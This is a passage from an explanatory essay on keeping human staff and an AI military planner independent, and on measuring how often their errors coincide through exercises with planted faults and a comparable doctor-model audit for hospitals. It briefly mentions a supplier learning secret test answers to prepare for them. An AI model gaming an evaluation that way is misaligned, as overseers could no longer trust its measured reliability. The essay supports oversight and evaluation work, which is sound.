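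The staff can also use sources that the planner has never processed, such as a prisoner's remarks, a farmer's account or a supply driver's report of tracks. Using them takes little time and makes the staff less dependent on the information they share with the planner, but these sources are patchy and may be hard to verify. They also stop being independent once a clerk types them into the system, because both planners then have them.

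A headquarters could hold such reports back from the AI planner until both drafts are complete. This keeps the evidence separate but makes the AI's plan worse, since it might have planned to go north if it had the missing report. The delay should therefore last only hours, and both planners should see everything before the commander decides. Urgent warnings should go to everyone at once.

### Methods

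A human planner who writes their own problem statement no longer works from the AI planner's version of the problem. Both planners still work from the original order, though, so both can inherit a mistake in it. Writing a short statement also takes time, but it would take much less than a full mission analysis, which took 14 students about five hours in the staff-college experiment.

Software engineers have similarly given teams different specifications of the same program. Bishop found it unclear whether this reduces shared mistakes enough to be worth doing routinely, and warned that the specifications might not be equivalent. That is a defect in software, where all the versions should do the same job, but it may be the most useful result in planning, since one team may have noticed that the task is to close the roads. The commander or headquarters that issued the order then has to decide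 which problem is the right one.

If the rival team asks that headquarters a question that reveals an ambiguity in the order, the AI planner should also receive the answer. Withholding it would make the two plans more different but also make one of them worse. In the more disciplined software experiments that Bishop describes, the coordinator likewise sent every correction to all the teams.

Planning from opposite assumptions removes only the assumptions the staff has identified. Errors the staff has recorded as facts remain, and the resulting plan may do worse in ordinary missions.

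A manual wargame, in which officers judge the results themselves, avoids the planner's simulation and any errors in its tables of weapon effects. The game still relies on the false map unless the rules let the enemy player place her forces anywhere the terrain allows, without seeing that map. She can't discover where the real enemy is, but she may show that the southern crossing would fail if a few battalions were in the woods. A careful game can take most of a day, and its results depend on the players' judgement, which doctrine and training have shaped.

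Deterministic checks are calculations that always give the same result from the same inputs. For example, 300 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart form a column 15 kilometres long, which needs 45 minutes to pass a point at 20 kilometres an hour. A plan that allows 20 minutes is wrong, however convincingly a language model presents it. Ghanem considers such checks fully independent of a model for the faults they cover, but sees their narrow coverage as their main weakness.

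These calculations take little time and few resources, and they would have caught the kind of fuel shortage that planners missed at the staff college. But they don't check their inputs, so if the manual gives an outdated bridge-building time, an impossible schedule will pass. They also do little about the main danger in the river example, where removing every failure from the staff's plans in ordinary missions would prevent only about two of the 38 joint failures.

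### People

Officers from another service bring different training and often different doctrine. An air planner may think of closing the roads from the air when army officers are thinking about bridges. But officers from another service would still use the same data feed and any doctrine that all the services share. They also need time to learn what the division can do, and their first plans may contain mistakes that its own staff would avoid.

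Allies may differ more, but being an ally does not guarantee independence. NATO uses one planning manual and one AI platform across its command structure, so an allied officer in a neighbouring headquarters could be working from nearly all the same inputs. An ally with its own intelligence sources would be much more useful, but secrecy rules may prevent it from explaining where a report came from, which makes the report hard to judge.

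Bringing in outside specialists reduces some of the effect of shared training. A hydrologist might know that the southern ford floods in spring, just as the Energy Department's centrifuge experts knew what the tubes could do. But specialists won't challenge the problem statement if the staff asks them only about details of the machine's plan. They may also know little about combat, so they are better at testing a premise than at writing a whole plan.

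A headquarters should ask how much each of these groups has used the AI planner or a related model. People who have never used one will become harder to find. A course on the weaknesses of AI is not a reliable substitute. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Incorrect recommendations from a language model still reduced their accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

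Ghanem recommends practicing regularly without AI and measuring how many planted faults each reviewer catches alone. This would take up some of a headquarters' training days, but it would show whether its officers can still plan well enough for their independence to be useful.

Bringing in new people has limited benefit if they read the same feed. If an allied team believes the false map as often as the division's staff does, the 36 joint failures from deceived sensors remain. Outsiders may distrust the map more, which would help, but a commander with money for only one change should usually spend it on independent information.

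### Planting errors on purpose

Even a headquarters that took all these steps would not know how often its two planners fail together. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for judging AI systems by how reliable they are together with people, and stresses that their errors must not be strongly correlated. Yet the article's projections multiply the two error rates, which assumes independence. On that assumption, a person who misses 20% of laboratory hazards and an AI that misses 30% would together miss 6%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.3, about the level that Tan and colleagues measured for fake photographs, they would together miss 11.5%.

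A headquarters can use exercises to measure how much the human and AI planners' errors overlap, because the exercise directors know the truth. The directors write a set of short planning problems and plant an error in some of them. Both planners answer every problem without seeing each other's work, and the directors record which answers would have failed. They should settle the correct answers beforehand, so that a persuasive plan can't change the marking.

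Different errors test different shared inputs:

- **Data feed:** the map omits a battalion, while one raw report mentions it.
- **Doctrine:** the manual gives a bridge-building time that is too short under drone attack.
- **Training:** the enemy does something that never happens in the usual exercises.
- **Problem statement:** it leaves out the instruction to stop the enemy escaping.

The directors can then calculate the coincident-failure ratio. If each planner fails on 21 of 200 problems, chance alone would produce about 2.2 joint failures (21 × 21 / 200), so eight joint failures would give a ratio of about 3.6.

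The river example's failure rates show how large such a test has to be. With 200 problems in the same proportions as the missions, independent planners would fail together about twice, and planners with the shared blind spot about eight times. Independent planners would fail together six or more times in only about 2.4% of tests, so a result that high would be strong evidence of a shared weakness. Planners with the shared blind spot would reach it in about 78% of tests, so the test would miss the problem roughly one time in five.

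A smaller overlap is harder to detect. If only half of the staff's hard missions are also hard for the machine, six or more joint failures would occur 32% of the time. The headquarters would need about 800 problems to have a 75% chance of detecting that overlap with a similar risk of a false alarm.

These numbers rule out full plans as test items. The 101st Airborne brigade needed about 23 hours for each complete order, so 200 orders would take more than six months around the clock. With only ten full plans, the most likely number of joint failures is zero whether or not the planners share a blind spot. Problems that take 20 minutes each are far more practical. Ten small teams could divide 200 of them and finish in about seven hours each, while the AI planner answered all 200. The result would describe the average team at the headquarters.

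A short problem such as "Where would you cross, and what would change your mind?" tests whether a planner accepts a false map, but not whether it can coordinate artillery, engineers and supply over three days. A few full plans would still help find the kinds of mistakes that short problems miss.

### The right mixture of problems

The link between the planners becomes visible only when the test includes ordinary problems, on which both usually succeed, as well as problems that contain an error. Directors might put an error in every problem to make joint failures common, but in the river example that would hide the blind spot completely. Each planner fails in 60% of deceived missions, and both fail in 36%, which is exactly what independence predicts for those missions alone. The ratio would be 1 even though the commander had no workable plan in more than a third of the problems.

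If 100 of the 200 problems contain a deception, independent planners with the same failure rates would fail together about 21 times and the river planners about 36 times, which raises the chance of detecting the difference to about 85%. But the ratio of the two counts falls from 3.5 to 1.7, although the planners have not changed. The directors therefore need to report failure rates separately for each type of problem and then weight them by how common each type is likely to be in war. Nobody knows those frequencies well, so the directors should try several values.

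The ordinary problems are also useful because officers who know that every map is false will distrust every map, which they would not do in a real headquarters. Mixing the test problems into normal training would reduce this distrust. Ghanem also recommends keeping test sets secret and changing them regularly, since anyone who learns the answers, whether an officer or a software company, can prepare for them.

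The answer key can be wrong too. In one software experiment that Bishop describes, an incorrect acceptance test had missed a fault in all the supposedly perfect versions, and comparing several programs exposed it. The directors should therefore investigate problems on which both planners reject the official answer, and withdraw the faulty ones.

If the staff will also review the AI's plan, their reviewing requires a different measurement. Ghanem compares how often a reviewer misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses errors from other sources. If officers miss 40% of the AI's own errors and 20% of comparable errors that the directors planted, the ratio is 2, which suggests that the officers share the AI's blind spots or trust its style of argument too much.

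### A similar audit for hospitals

Amoei and colleagues propose a case-by-case audit for hospitals that are considering an AI system for diagnosis. A doctor records a diagnosis and treatment plan before seeing the model's answer. The hospital then gives a fixed version of the model the same information and scores both answers against a reference chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups. The table shows their invented example alongside the river example.

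| Result | Hospital, per 1,000 cases | River example, per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 828 |
| Only the human wrong | 80 | 67 |
| Only the AI wrong | 60 | 67 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 38 |
| Both wrong if independent | 7 | 11 |

Overall accuracy would hide these differences. In the hospital example, the doctor and the model fail together about 2.1 times as often as they would by chance.

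Independence is also hard to prove in this example. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of joint errors runs from 0.9% to 2.5%. Suppose the hospital accepts a model only if an audit shows that joint errors are no more than 1.2 times the number expected by chance. A model whose errors were independent of the doctors' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

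No headquarters could run 20,000 planning problems. Even if its 200-problem test produced two joint failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%, more than three times the rate expected by chance. The test is good at exposing a badly matched pair, but a reassuring result doesn't prove that the pair is well matched, so a commander who gets one should still want separate information.

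Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital use the results to restrict a model to the kinds of case where its errors and the doctors' overlap little, rather than make a single yes-or-no decision. They also suggest a stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. In the same way, a headquarters might accept a rival option from its ordinary staff for a supply move but require a separate patrol before a river crossing. When the doctor and the model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would ask a second doctor who has not been involved. A commander could similarly ask an officer who has seen neither plan to examine the disputed fact.

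Evidence also suggests that a model can copy people. In 58 cases from a randomised trial, the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, but only 3% when it answered first. Officers and the AI planner therefore each need to draft without seeing the other's plan. If officers upload their draft to a shared system that the AI planner reads, its plan may stop being an alternative to theirs.

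The audit is only a proposal, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own unaided doctors and a fixed model. Hospitals learn the correct diagnosis in many cases, while a headquarters has to use invented problems. Both would have to repeat the audit whenever the model changes, because a new version can be more accurate on average but make more of its errors on problems that people also get wrong. If the supplier updates the planner every few months, a headquarters would need new problems each time.
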